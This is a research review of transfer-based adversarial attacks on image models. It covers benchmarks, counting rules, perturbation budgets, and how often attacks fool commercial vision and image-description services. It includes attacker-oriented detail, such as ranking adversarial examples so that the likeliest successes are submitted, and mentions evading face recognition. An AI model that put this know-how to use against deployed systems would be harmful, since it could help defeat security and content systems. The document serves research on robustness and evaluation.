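Lu and colleagues report that, with perturbations limited to 16/255, their attack left mAP 52% lower and mean IoU 31% lower than the best competing attack did, in a comparison that included DIM. Attacking the middle layers of VGG-16 did the most damage. For every attack tested on detectors, increasing the number of steps, up to 500, either helped or made no difference, whereas the momentum attacks on classifiers peak at about ten steps.

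The best attack for one task can be a poor choice for another. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested dispersion reduction on ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 10/255 and VGG-16 as the source. It left the six other networks with 63% accuracy, while DIM left them with 21%. The budget was smaller than in the detection tests, but it was the same for both attacks, so it is unlikely to explain DIM's large advantage.

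A similar architecture may matter more for transfer than a shared task. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) attacked detection and segmentation models and found that perturbations transferred between similar architectures regardless of task. They transferred less well between different architectures, so those models agreed with each other more under attack. The paper concludes that the backbone plays a larger role than the task, which is consistent with attacks on CLIP's encoder also damaging detectors and segmentation systems built on it.

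## Does one adversarial image fool many models at once?

Few adversarial images fool every model in a varied group. In a 2023 benchmark with 18 target networks, the attack that did best on this measure fooled about nine networks per image, but only 5.56% of its images fooled all 18. Some images fool almost any network and others fool none, so an average transfer rate is a poor guide to whether a particular image will fool a given network.

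### What an average rate leaves out

Suppose an attacker tests 100 adversarial images on ten target models and the average transfer rate is 40%. Then 400 of the 1,000 tests succeeded, but those successes could be spread across the images and models in very different ways.

| Pattern of the 400 successes | Images that fool at least one target | Images that fool all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 40 images fool every target and 60 fool none | 40% | 40% |
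| Every image fools exactly four targets | 100% | 0% |
| Each test succeeds independently with probability 0.4 | 99.4% | 0.01% |

All three cases could produce the same transfer matrix, with a rate of 40% on every target. The matrix does limit the share of images that fool every target, which cannot exceed the lowest rate on any single target.

### Eighteen targets of four types

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues measured the average transfer rate and the number of targets that each image fooled. Their targets were four CNNs, seven transformers, four spiking networks and three dynamic networks. The spiking networks, whose units send a pulse only when their accumulated input reaches a threshold, were converted from CNNs. The dynamic networks first process a shrunken copy of the image and then, if their confidence is low, smaller regions of the original.

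Seven of the 18 models also served as sources: VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, Inception v3, ViT-B/16, DeiT-B and Swin-B. Yu and colleagues took 5,000 ImageNet images that all seven classify correctly and ran 12 attacks with a budget of 16/255, although some attacks work only on certain sources. The table shows the attacks' average fooled-source rates, in percent, for each type of target, excluding the source itself.

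| Source and attack | CNNs | Transformers | Spiking networks | Dynamic networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PGD | 34.0 | 3.4 | 45.4 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-50, LinBP | 80.0 | 11.4 | 82.9 | 23.3 |
| ResNet-50, SGM | 70.8 | 16.3 | 68.7 | 23.6 |
| ViT-B/16, PGD | 11.6 | 31.8 | 40.9 | 8.2 |
| ViT-B/16, DI | 36.5 | 66.2 | 58.0 | 23.2 |

LinBP ignores a network's nonlinear layers when it computes the gradient. SGM gives more weight to gradients that pass through skip connections, the shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer. DI applies the same random resizing and padding as DIM.

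In the 2023 benchmark, 2.34% of PGD examples transfer from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16, and 10.20% transfer from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50. Mahmood and colleagues report much higher rates, 23.8% and 44.0%, using the best of three attacks at about the same perturbation budget. With MI-FGSM, the benchmark's rates rise to 6.16% and 21.58%, so the choice of attack explains only part of the difference.

Adversarial images from both sources easily fool spiking networks. Some of these networks' errors may be unrelated to the attack, because an image could be selected even if any of the 11 networks used only as targets misclassified the clean version.

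Yu and colleagues scored each attack under three protocols. The first averages the outputs of all 18 networks and counts how often this combined model is wrong. The second counts how many networks each image fools, and the third counts only images that fool all 18.

| Source and attack | Combined model fooled | Targets fooled per image | All 18 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PGD | 2.68% | 4.22 | 0.10% |
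| ResNet-50, LinBP | 13.44% | 8.29 | 0.52% |
| ResNet-50, SGM | 21.62% | 7.74 | 1.22% |
| DenseNet-121, DI | 20.10% | 7.82 | 0.82% |
| Inception v3, ILA | 1.98% | 5.52 | 0.04% |
| ViT-B/16, PGD | 7.22% | 5.11 | 0.40% |
| ViT-B/16, DI | 36.62% | 9.40 | 5.56% |
| DeiT-B, DI | 27.74% | 9.49 | 5.28% |

The 18 targets include the source model, which almost every adversarial image fools. SGM images made on ResNet-50 fool the other 17 targets about 40% of the time on average, as in the invented example, but only 1.22% of the images fool all 17.

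The second protocol adds little to the average transfer rate, because the mean number of targets fooled is the sum of the transfer rates. The other two protocols can change which attack looks best. LinBP fools more targets per image than SGM, but SGM fools all 18 more than twice as often. LinBP does better on CNNs and spiking networks, which are easy to fool, while SGM does better on the transformers that keep most images from fooling every target. ILA, which strengthens an existing perturbation at one internal layer, is a more extreme case. With Inception v3 as the source model, it fools an average of 5.52 targets per image, but only about two of the 5,000 images fool every target.

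The paper's abstract states that no single adversarial example transfers to all the popular models, but its own results show that 5.56% of the 5,000 images, or about 278, did.

That number is also far higher than it would be if the 17 targets responded independently to DI examples from ViT-B/16. In that case, the share of images that fooled all of them would be the product of their transfer rates, which is less than one in 500,000. An image that fools one target must therefore be much more likely than average to fool the others. The share that fools every target can't exceed the lowest of the 17 transfer rates, which is 19.82%, for a dynamic network.

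### Fragile and resistant images

Part of the reason is that some images are easier to attack on any network. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) attacked all 19,025 ImageNet validation images that seven networks classify correctly. Five of the networks were CNNs and two were transformers, which gives 42 source-target pairs. They used a Carlini-Wagner attack and PGD with a budget of about 38/255. With both attacks, they optimized each image toward a random wrong label on the source network, but counted any wrong label on the target network as a success.

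| Successful transfers, out of 42 pairs | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,445 | 18% |
| 1 to 10 | 9,680 | 51% |
| 11 to 25 | about 4,690 | 25% |
| More than 25 | about 1,210 | 6% |

Even random noise or a change of contrast, within the same perturbation budget, changed at least one network's prediction on 49% of these images.

Ozbulak and colleagues also tested how much a transfer rate depends on which images a study samples. They took 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images and measured PGD transfer from ViT-B to ViT-L on each. The rate averaged 44.7% and ranged from 38.7% to 51.2%. Ordinary sampling error would produce about the same 12.5-point gap between the highest and lowest of 10,000 draws, although Ozbulak and colleagues present it as a warning about random sampling. Most samples should fall within about three points of the average.

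Selecting images by how confidently the network classifies them has a much larger effect. The paper divides the second-highest class probability by the highest, so a ratio near 1 means low confidence. The average transfer rate from ViT-B to ViT-L was 72.8% for the tenth of images with the highest ratios and 27.5% for the tenth with the lowest. The attack and budget were the same for both groups.

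Images that resist one attack seem to resist others too. In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon ran three transfer attacks between 48 ImageNet models on 100 images. When one attack needed a large change to fool a given target, the others usually did too.

### One hundred perturbations of the same image

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, separated the effect of the image from that of the perturbation. They trained 101 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. They used one network to compute 100 perturbations for each of 100 images, then tested the resulting 10,000 adversarial examples on the other 100.

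On average, an example fooled 36% of the target models, and 23% of the targets gave the same wrong label as the source model. Success depended more on the image than on the perturbation. The standard deviation of success rates was 0.45 across all examples but averaged 0.19 among perturbations of the same image. On MNIST, where the average success rate was only 8%, the figures were 0.18 and 0.02.

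Different perturbations of the same CIFAR-10 image could still fool widely different numbers of target networks, so they did not all fool the same set. The sets might overlap heavily, with a stronger perturbation fooling every network that a weaker one does and a few more.

Katzir and Elovici report that fooling all 100 targets was extremely rare. Their overall standard deviation suggests that many examples came close, however. For success rates with mean $p$, the standard deviation cannot exceed

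$$\sqrt{p(1-p)} = \sqrt{0.36 \times 0.64} = 0.48$$

and it reaches this limit only if every example fools either all the targets or none. At 0.45, most examples must have fooled nearly all the networks or nearly none, which resembles the first row of the invented example.

This pattern applies to networks that share an architecture and training set. When Katzir and Elovici tested their MNIST examples on 100 random forests, which combine many decision trees, the average success rate was 74%, compared with 8% for CNNs. The correlation between an example's success on the two kinds of classifier was only 0.24.

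### Do two fooled models make the same mistake?

Two models fooled by the same image may assign it different wrong labels. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) counted how often the wrong labels match in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. In one test, they ran a targeted ten-step PGD attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a perturbation L2 norm of at most 1.0. They crafted the adversarial images using either ResNet-18 alone or ResNet-18 together with DenseNet-121, and tested them on VGG-16.

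| Source | Fooled ResNet-18 | Also fooled VGG-16 | Same wrong label, out of those that fooled both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4,586 | 676 | 63% |
| ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 | 3,012 | 1,058 | 80% |

CIFAR-10 has nine wrong labels for each image, so two models that picked wrong labels at random would agree 11% of the time. With more classes, agreement is lower but still well above chance. On photographs of 100 aircraft types, targeted attacks on ResNet-18 that fooled VGG-16 produced the same wrong label in 6% to 10% of cases, compared with 1% by chance, according to the paper's supplement. Untargeted attacks produced more matches. When the two models disagreed under an untargeted single-step attack, they often chose aircraft from the same manufacturer.

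Larger perturbations did not remove the disagreements, which Waseda and colleagues attribute to "non-robust features", patterns that help predict a label but mean nothing to people. One image can contain such patterns for several classes, and two models may weight them differently.

The supplement shows how this could work with two linear classifiers that choose between labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Both use $d$ weak features, each with mean $\eta y$ plus random noise. Classifier A gives feature $i$ a weight proportional to $i$, and classifier B uses the same weights in reverse order. An attacker shifts the first half of the features by $2\eta$ towards the wrong label, which reverses their means. The average scores, before scaling, become

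$$\text{A: } +\frac{d^2}{4}\,\eta y \qquad\qquad \text{B: } -\frac{d^2}{4}\,\eta y$$

With 1,000 features and $\eta = 0.11$, classifiers A and B are both more than 99% accurate on clean data. After the attack, A is still more than 90% accurate because it relies mostly on the untouched half, while B's accuracy falls below 10%.

Waseda and colleagues tested the idea on real networks by altering single images to make ResNet-18 predict one random class and VGG-16 another. This worked on both models for 95% of CIFAR-10 images. They then trained new networks on the altered images, labelled with the class chosen for one of the two models, and tested them on ordinary photographs. With the ResNet-18 labels, the new networks scored 51% and 54%, so the perturbations must have contained useful patterns for those classes. With the VGG-16 labels, a new VGG-16 scored 71% but a new ResNet-18 scored 10.2%,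 no better than guessing, so the evidence for useful patterns in this case depends on which network is trained.

### Attackers who need one success

An attacker who can try many images needs only one that works, so it helps that some images transfer more easily than others. If the first image fails, trying a new image usually works better than trying a new perturbation of the same one. An attacker who must use a particular image can change the source model instead. Maho and colleagues found that the source model that was most often the best was still beaten by another on about 40% of images. Among the 60 deepfake detectors, picking the best source model and attack for each image raised success from an average of 7.21% or 19.52% to 64.48%, even when the source models most similar to the target were excluded.

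Some attackers get only one attempt. Katzir and Elovici give the example of someone trying to pass an airport's face recognition system, for whom even a 20% chance of detection is too high. They argue that transfer is of little use to such attackers because nobody can predict whether a given example will work. When they made matching examples on two source models that differed only in starting weights, the results on the target models agreed 80% of the time. Agreement fell to 27% when they left out the examples that fooled no target.

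Their perturbations ended very close to the source's decision boundary, though, where small differences between networks matter most. An attacker can also use more than one model to make the prediction. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, a later paper that Elovici co-wrote, compute examples on one model and then test them on a set $F_0$ of others. Each example gets the score

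$$S(x^{adv}) = \frac{1}{|F_0|}\sum_{f\in F_0}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x^{adv}) \ne y\right]$$

which is the share of these models that it fools. The attacker submits only the examples with the highest scores. This raised success from about 20%, the rate for a random choice, to nearly the highest rate possible with the available examples, and to 100% in some cases.

Ranking works because an image that fools several models is likely to fool another. The scores would not help if every image fooled a similar number of models, as in the second row of the invented example. Levy and colleagues therefore propose measuring "transferability at $k$", the success rate of the attacker's $k$ highest-ranked examples, instead of the average over all examples.

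### Defenders who run several models

How much a defender gains from using several models depends on how the system combines them. If one wrong answer is enough to cause harm, every added model gives the attacker another chance. Averaging the outputs helps more. SGM examples from ResNet-50 fool the other 17 networks about 40% of the time on average but fool the combined model only 21.62% of the time, even though it includes ResNet-50.

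A system could also refuse to answer unless its models agree. In the CIFAR-10 test, 676 of the 5,000 images fooled both ResNet-18 and VGG-16, but only 426 received the same wrong label from both and would pass this check. Adding DenseNet-121 as a second source model raised that number to 842, so the protection weakens when the attacker also uses several models.

The models need to differ in more than their training images. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) examines a defence that trains each member of a group on a differently transformed copy of the same data. Adversarial examples made on the model trained on untransformed data fooled the others 49.53% of the time with FGSM and 65.88% with PGD. Mixing CNNs and transformers gives more protection against an attacker who has only one of them as a source. Mahmood and colleagues showed, with a joint attack on a transformer and a CNN,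 that it gives much less against an attacker who has both.

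## How do benchmarks measure transfer, and how far do their choices move the result?

A benchmark fixes the models, images, perturbation budget and counting rule so that researchers can compare attacks. These choices differ between benchmarks and can change a transfer rate more than tenfold. For simple attacks crafted on ResNet-50 and tested on the transformer ViT-B/16 with a budget of about 16/255, published rates range from 2.34% to 31.4%. Differences in the attack and counting rule explain part of this spread, and differences in the networks' weights probably explain much of the rest.

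### TA-Bench

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduces TA-Bench, which implements more than 30 transfer attacks. Its ten main networks serve as both sources and targets. Five are CNNs (ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception v3, EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-B) and four are transformers (ViT-B, DeiT-B, BEiT-B and Swin-B). The tenth, MLP-Mixer-B, combines image patches using fully connected layers instead of attention.

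TA-Bench tests attacks on 5,000 ImageNet validation images that all the targets classify correctly. In the main experiments, each attack takes 100 steps of 1/255 within a budget of 8/255. TA-Bench reports the target's accuracy after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Li and colleagues prefer accuracy because others can then add a target without choosing new images. The ten main networks have 100% clean accuracy on these images, so subtracting the reported accuracy from 100% gives the both-correct transfer rate.

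The headline score averages over the nine other networks for each source, then over the ten sources:

$$\bar{a} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{1}{9}\sum_{j\ne i} a_{i,j}$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the accuracy of target $j$ on examples made on source $i$. The benchmark also gives the averages for the best and worst sources, since some attacks work well only on certain architectures.

In practice, classifiers normally resize and crop an image before classifying it, but many earlier evaluations left this step out. ResNet-50, for example, resizes an image to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. Li and colleagues made I-FGSM examples on ResNet-50 and tested them with and without each target's resizing and cropping. The mean error rate was 13.84% without this step and 12.21% with it. If they selected the images with the step in place, leaving it out could also cause a few errors on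 clean images, which would account for part of the difference.

The choice of attack matters far more. Li and colleagues searched for the best combination of image transformations and update rules, and the one they found lowers average accuracy to 42.42%, compared with 91.58% under plain I-FGSM. At each step, it adds random noise to the image, removes random patches of the perturbation, resizes and pads the image as DIM does, and shifts the image. It then applies PI-FGSM, a version of MI-FGSM that uses the previous gradient to look one step ahead.

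Using MI-FGSM instead of PI-FGSM gives 42.46%, so the choice between these momentum rules hardly matters. Adding more transformations can weaken the attack. Adding Admix raises average accuracy to 44.11%. Li and colleagues suggest this happens because the altered image no longer resembles the source model's training images.

The table gives average accuracy over the ten sources, in percent.

| Targets and budget | I-FGSM | Best combination |
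|---|---|---|
| Ten main networks, 8/255 | 91.58 | 42.42 |
| Ten main networks, 16/255 | 83.71 | 22.73 |
| 15 further networks, 8/255 | 93.36 | 52.65 |
| Three adversarially trained networks, 8/255 | 96.25 | 94.72 |

At 8/255, switching from I-FGSM to the combination lowers accuracy by 49 points. Doubling the budget lowers it by only 8 points with I-FGSM and 20 with the combination. The further networks are 10 points more accurate than the main ten under the combination, but the gap is much smaller under I-FGSM because both sets resist it so well. Many of the further networks are larger, but part of the 10-point gap may arise because Li and colleagues chose the combination for its results on the main ten.

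### Rankings that depend on the basic attack

Researchers often test a new technique by adding it to I-FGSM or MI-FGSM. TA-Bench adds techniques to both I-FGSM and the best combination. The next table gives the average accuracy of the nine other main networks, in percent, with ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 8/255.

| Added technique | With I-FGSM | With the best combination |
|---|---|---|
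| None | 87.79 | 35.70 |
| RFA (adversarially trained source) | 47.49 | 43.00 |
| DRA (fine-tuned source) | 48.55 | 51.10 |
| MoreBayesian (many sampled versions of the source) | 63.40 | 27.09 |
| NAA (attack on important features) | 70.34 | 38.04 |
| SGM (more gradient through skip connections) | 72.56 | 31.97 |
| LGV (several networks from further training) | 74.84 | 31.82 |

RFA and DRA improve I-FGSM more than any other technique, but they weaken the combination and rank last there. The effect of RFA also depends on the perturbation budget. At 16/255 it improves both attacks, lowering accuracy from 76.99% to 15.18% with I-FGSM and from 15.30% to 9.67% with the combination. An adversarially trained source can therefore look much better or slightly worse than an ordinary one on the same targets, depending on the attack and the budget.

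The best of the ten sources also changes, from ResNet-50 with I-FGSM to ViT-B with the combination, which leaves an average accuracy of 32.74%. An attacker relying on a benchmark that used only I-FGSM would therefore choose a weaker source and a weaker technique.

*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 23 attacks, mostly at a perturbation budget of 16/255, using only the core technique of each. It found that generative attacks, which train a network to produce perturbations, usually transfer best. In TA-Bench, with ResNet-152 as the source, the best generative attack, GAPF, leaves 52.91% accuracy, while the combination of techniques leaves 31.14%. One reason for the disagreement is that the main comparison in Zhao and colleagues' paper did not combine techniques. Another is the perturbation budget, as seen in the paper's error rates for ViT-B/16.

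| Attack on ResNet-50 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 12.7% | 21.2% |
| DI (random resizing and padding) | 20.7% | 36.9% |
| GAPF | 22.9% | 72.5% |
| CDA | 15.9% | 82.1% |

CDA, a generative attack, does worse than DI at a perturbation budget of 8/255 but more than twice as well at 16/255, although Zhao and colleagues describe the patterns at the two budgets as consistent. Most attacks in *BlackboxBench* kept their rank as the budget changed, but CDA's reversal shows that this does not hold for every generative attack.

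The choice of defence can also reverse a ranking of attacks. Against NRP, a network designed to remove perturbations before classification, DI succeeds on 81.4% of images and CDA on 3.9%. Against DiffPure, which cleans the image with a diffusion model, DI succeeds on 16.1% and CDA on 62.0%. Zhao and colleagues explain that NRP's training prepared it for smooth perturbations like CDA's, while DiffPure adds and removes fine random noise.

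### Unequal computation

An attack that averages the gradient over 20 altered copies of the image at each step has an advantage over one that uses a single copy.

Zhao and colleagues measured this advantage with Inception v3 as the source and ResNet-50 as the target. Variance tuning, the method behind VMI-FGSM, succeeded on 68.62% of images with 20 copies, while DI succeeded on 65.38% with one. With 20 copies, DI's rate rose to 76.46%. When all methods used the same number of copies, DI and TI, an older method that shifts the image, beat three later input transformation methods in every setting tested.

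TA-Bench supports the same criticism. Li and colleagues found that simple baselines transferred better than variance tuning and two other attacks when all of them used the same kinds of image alteration and the same number of gradient computations. The gains reported for the three attacks may therefore come mainly from averaging over altered copies, which the baselines also do.

The problem may persist in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues. For transfer from ResNet-50 to ViT, it ranks Admix (32.5%) above DIM (27.5%). Zhao and colleagues gave each method five copies and found the opposite order, with Admix at 26.5% and DI at 36.9%. In their original forms, Admix averages over several copies and DIM uses one, so the difference in the number of copies could explain the reversal. The 2026 benchmark also adds momentum to both attacks, but Zhao and colleagues found that adding momentum left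 the relative performance of such methods largely unchanged.

Random variation between runs is small by comparison. Zhao and colleagues repeated their tests five times on 1,000 images. Sixteen of the 23 attacks gave identical results each time, and the standard deviation for the other seven was at most 1.3 percentage points.

### What a perturbation budget leaves out

*Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Petrov and Hospedales, 2019) criticised comparisons that use only a few attack settings, a problem it called "parameter overfitting". One attack may transfer better than another simply because it changes the image more. Applying the same few limits on the size of the change to every attack does not fully solve this, because attacks work at very different scales. On one sample image, the first successful perturbation from a contrast-reduction attack had a mean squared error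 about 12,000 times that of DeepFool, which searches for a very small change.

They instead ran each attack at high strength and then clipped the finished perturbation to a series of limits, from 0 to 150 on the 0–255 scale. They also rounded every pixel to a whole number, since common image formats cannot store fractions. Rounding can undo an attack that only just crosses a decision boundary.

However, the effect of clipping afterwards depends on the attack. Clipping an FGSM image to a smaller budget gives the same image as running FGSM at that budget, but this isn't true of I-FGSM. Its later gradients come from images far outside the smaller budget, so the clipped image may be weaker than one made for that budget.

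Petrov and Hospedales used 496 images that all five of their networks classified correctly with at least 98% confidence. This selection reduces the errors that random noise would cause, but it probably also lowers transfer rates. In tests by Ozbulak and colleagues, images that the network classified confidently were much harder to attack.

Attacks with the same strict budget can change an image by different amounts overall, so Zhao and colleagues compared the attacks on five measures of visibility, including PSNR. The figures below are approximate root mean square changes (RMSD), converted from their average PSNR figures at 16/255.

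| Attack on ResNet-50 | RMSD (0–255 scale) | Error on ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.0 | 21.2% |
| DI | 10.2 | 36.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 14.6 | 31.4% |
| CDA | 15.7 | 82.1% |

DI transfers much better than PGD while changing the image by almost the same amount, so its perturbations must point in more transferable directions. MI-FGSM changes the image by nearly 50% more than PGD, which may explain some of its advantage. Comparing the two at equal RMSD would show how much.

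Nearly all 23 attacks were more visible than PGD on the five measures. The main exception, an attack made on an adversarially trained source model, scored better than PGD on structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how well the image keeps its structure. Ten graduate students also compared 3,000 pairs of adversarial images and judged those from generative attacks to have the lowest visual quality. The study used only ten original photographs, so it is better evidence of large differences than of small ones.

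Perturbations can also reveal which attack produced them. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to identify the attack from the image alone. It was right 60.43% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing among PGD and the 23 transfer attacks. CDA was especially easy to recognise from its effects because classifiers labelled almost all its images "harp".

### Eight rates for one pair of networks

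The table lists published rates for simple attacks from ResNet-50 to a vision transformer, all at about 16/255. Yu and colleagues (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*), Zhao and colleagues, and Mahmood and colleagues identify the target as ViT-B/16. Wang and colleagues list it only as "ViT", without a size or patch width, so it may be a different network.

| Study | Attack | Images | Target's clean error | Rate |
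|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | PGD, 40 steps | 5,000 that seven networks classify correctly | 0% | 2.34% |
| Yu and colleagues | MI-FGSM | Same 5,000 | 0% | 6.16% |
| Wang and colleagues | I-FGSM, 10 steps | 1,000, all counted | Probably 7.5% or less | 7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | FGSM | Same 1,000 | Probably 7.5% or less | 11.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | MI-FGSM, 10 steps | Same 1,000 | Probably 7.5% or less | 14.5% |
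| Zhao and colleagues | PGD, 50 steps | 5,000 that four CNNs classify correctly | 5.3% | 21.2% |
| Mahmood and colleagues | Best of FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM | 1,000 that both networks classify correctly | 0% | 23.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | MI-FGSM, 10 steps | Same 5,000 | 5.3% | 31.4% |

The choice of attack explains the differences within each study. Switching from PGD or I-FGSM to MI-FGSM raises the transfer rate by 4 points in Yu and colleagues' study, 7 in Wang and colleagues' and 10 in Zhao and colleagues'. Mahmood and colleagues' rate is also higher because they take the best of three attacks.

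Clean errors explain some of the differences between studies. If a target misclassifies a share $c$ of the clean images, and all of these stay misclassified after the attack, an all-images error of $r$ corresponds to a rate among the remaining images of

$$r' = \frac{r-c}{1-c}$$

If Wang and colleagues' ViT has the same 5.3% clean error as Zhao and colleagues', correcting for that error lowers its I-FGSM rate from 7.5% to 2.3%, almost exactly Yu and colleagues' PGD rate. Its MI-FGSM rate falls to 9.7%, fairly close to Yu and colleagues' 6.16%. The clean error comes from another study, so this shows only that the counting rule could explain most of the gap.

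After the same correction, Zhao and colleagues' PGD rate falls from 21.2% to 16.8%, still about seven times Yu and colleagues' 2.34%. Even at half the budget, Zhao and colleagues' corrected PGD rate is 7.8%. The two counting rules cannot explain this gap, because PGD fooled ResNet-50 on every image in Yu and colleagues' test, so their fooled-source and both-correct rates are the same for this pair.

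Image selection probably contributes to the difference. Yu and colleagues kept only images that three transformers and four CNNs all classify correctly, which removes many of the images that are hard for transformers. But even if this stricter filter removed another tenth of Zhao and colleagues' remaining images, and the attack had fooled ViT on all of them, the rate on the rest would still be about 7.6%. Sampling error is less than half a percentage point either way for a rate of 2.34% on 5,000 images, which is too small to matter.

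The remaining difference most likely comes from different weights under the same model names, since a different training regime more than halved transfer within one architecture in Hwang and colleagues' tests. The published descriptions do not separate this effect from the effects of smaller differences in code and attack settings. Running one study's attack on the other's images and weights, swapping one at a time, would separate them.

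These eight rates don't show what a strong attack can achieve. With a perturbation limit of only 8/255, TA-Bench's best combination with SGM transfers from ResNet-50 to ViT-B at a rate of 51.68%, lowering ViT-B's accuracy to 48.32%.

### What a reported rate must state

Readers can compare a paper's transfer rate with others only if the paper gives enough detail to repeat the measurement. The table lists the main details and the benchmarks that provide or recommend them.

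| What to state | Where benchmarks cover it |
|---|---|
| Exact source and target weights | Yu and colleagues release their model files. TA-Bench takes its main models from one public library. |
| The list of images and how the authors chose them | TA-Bench promises the file names of its 5,000 images. |
| Counting rule and clean error on the same images | Zhao and colleagues list clean accuracy beside the attack results. TA-Bench selects images that its targets classify correctly. |
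| Budget, steps, step size and copies per step | Zhao and colleagues recommend equal settings for similar attacks and a curve of success against iterations. |
| Resizing, cropping and rounding | TA-Bench applies each target's own resizing and cropping. Petrov and Hospedales round pixels to whole numbers. |
| Visibility | Zhao and colleagues recommend several measures in addition to the budget. |

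Papers can use the same name for different attacks. In TA-Bench and in Zhao and colleagues' work, "PI" refers to the momentum method that looks one step ahead. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, PI-FGSM is an attack that spreads excess perturbation to neighbouring pixels. From ResNet-50 to the transformer, Zhao and colleagues report a rate of 33.3% for PI, and Wang and colleagues report 16.3% for PI-FGSM.

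Other researchers do not have to follow these benchmarks' rules, and the rules are incomplete. TA-Bench includes the target's resizing and cropping but does not measure how visible the perturbations are. Zhao and colleagues measure visibility but do not preprocess the adversarial images they feed to undefended targets.

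## Do laboratory rates hold against deployed systems?

Transfer attacks also work on deployed systems, but laboratory rates are a poor guide to how often. A 2022 study of four commercial image-labelling services counted an error when the service stopped returning a correct label. The average error rate under attack ranged from 6% to 23%, and some of those errors were probably unrelated to the attack. Tests in 2026 on commercial models that describe images in words instead counted a success when the model described another image that the attacker chose. Strong attacks succeeded on roughly 60% to 80% of images at a budget of 16/255.

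### What differs from the laboratory

Most of the laboratory networks were trained on the same public images and assign one label from the same list. Operators of commercial services usually disclose neither their training images nor their architectures. A service may also resize or compress images before classifying them, although in TA-Bench the target's own resizing and cropping made little difference to the error rate.

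A service's answers are also harder to mark as right or wrong. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a baseball photograph that AWS Rekognition labels "Sports" (91.7% confidence), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). The top label differs from ImageNet's, but none of the three is wrong. Mao and colleagues also mention cases where a service returns "gun" or "knife" but the attacker's own network has only "weapon", and cases where the service's labels are in Chinese.

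### Four commercial vision services

Liu and colleagues' 2016 study also tested one commercial service, Clarifai. Mao and colleagues tested four: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. Their two tasks were naming the object in photographs from ten ImageNet classes and labeling faces as male or female, which Google's service does not do.

For each task, they made adversarial examples from 200 images in 180 different ways, or 36,000 examples in total. They varied:

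- the source's architecture (ResNet, VGG-16 or Inception v3) and, for ResNets, its depth (18, 34 or 50 layers)
- whether the source was pretrained
- its training images (unchanged, augmented or adversarially perturbed)
- the attack, with nine to choose from.

The budget was 0.1 (about 26/255), which can leave faint visible noise.

To define success, Mao and colleagues looked at each service's labels for the unaltered images and listed the ones that fit each class. They ignored labels with less than 50% confidence from Google and AWS, or less than 10% from Alibaba and Baidu, which give many of their labels low scores. They then calculated two rates:

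- The **misclassification rate** is the share of adversarial examples for which no acceptable label remains.
- The **matching rate** is the share for which the service returns the same wrong label as the source, or an equivalent one.

A service returns several labels for an image, so they can include both the source model's mistake and a correct label. The rates also depend on which labels are counted as correct and which are counted as matching the mistake. Leaving out an acceptable correct label raises the misclassification rate, and leaving out an acceptable match lowers the matching rate.

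The table gives average rates, in percent, over the 162 settings with ResNet sources.

| Service | Objects, misclassified | Objects, matched | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 10.0 | – | – |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 11.7 |
| AWS | 7.1 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Alibaba | 6.4 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

Mao and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the services, because the rates depend on the chosen classes, label lists and confidence thresholds.

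Some of the object errors were probably not caused by the attacks. The study's regression coefficients imply that Google's service misclassifies about 18% of images under DeepFool and about 30% under FGSM. DeepFool's very small changes rarely transfer, so the service would probably misclassify most of those 18% without an attack. For AWS and Alibaba, the estimates are about 2% or less under DeepFool and 14% under FGSM. All of these are rough because the regression assumes that each attack adds the same amount to the error rate on every service.

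Mao and colleagues also tested an attack that uses no gradients. It shifts every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random, trying up to 1,000 patterns per image until one fools the source model. The services misclassified 16.5% (AWS) to 39.1% (Google) of the resulting images, more than under many of the gradient-based attacks. Noise this strong may cause many of these errors by itself. Submitting one random pattern per image, without checking it on the source model, would show how much selecting patterns on that model adds to the error rate.

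The source models were also weaker than those in most laboratory studies. For the object task, they were trained on about 4,000 images, although some had been pretrained on all of ImageNet. Stronger source models might have produced higher transfer rates.

### Which laboratory findings held

| Laboratory finding | Result on the commercial services |
|---|---|
| Single-step attacks transfer better than plain iterative ones | Held: FGSM caused 7 points more object error than PGD |
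| Attacks that minimise the change transfer poorly | Held: Carlini-Wagner caused 12 points less object error than FGSM |
| Images that are hard to classify are easier to attack | Held |
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Held only in part: matching rates were low but clearly above zero |
| Shallower sources are better | Failed for objects: ResNet depth made no clear difference |
| VGG is the best source family | Failed: no family was consistently best |
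| A higher Carlini-Wagner confidence setting improves transfer | Failed in many cases |

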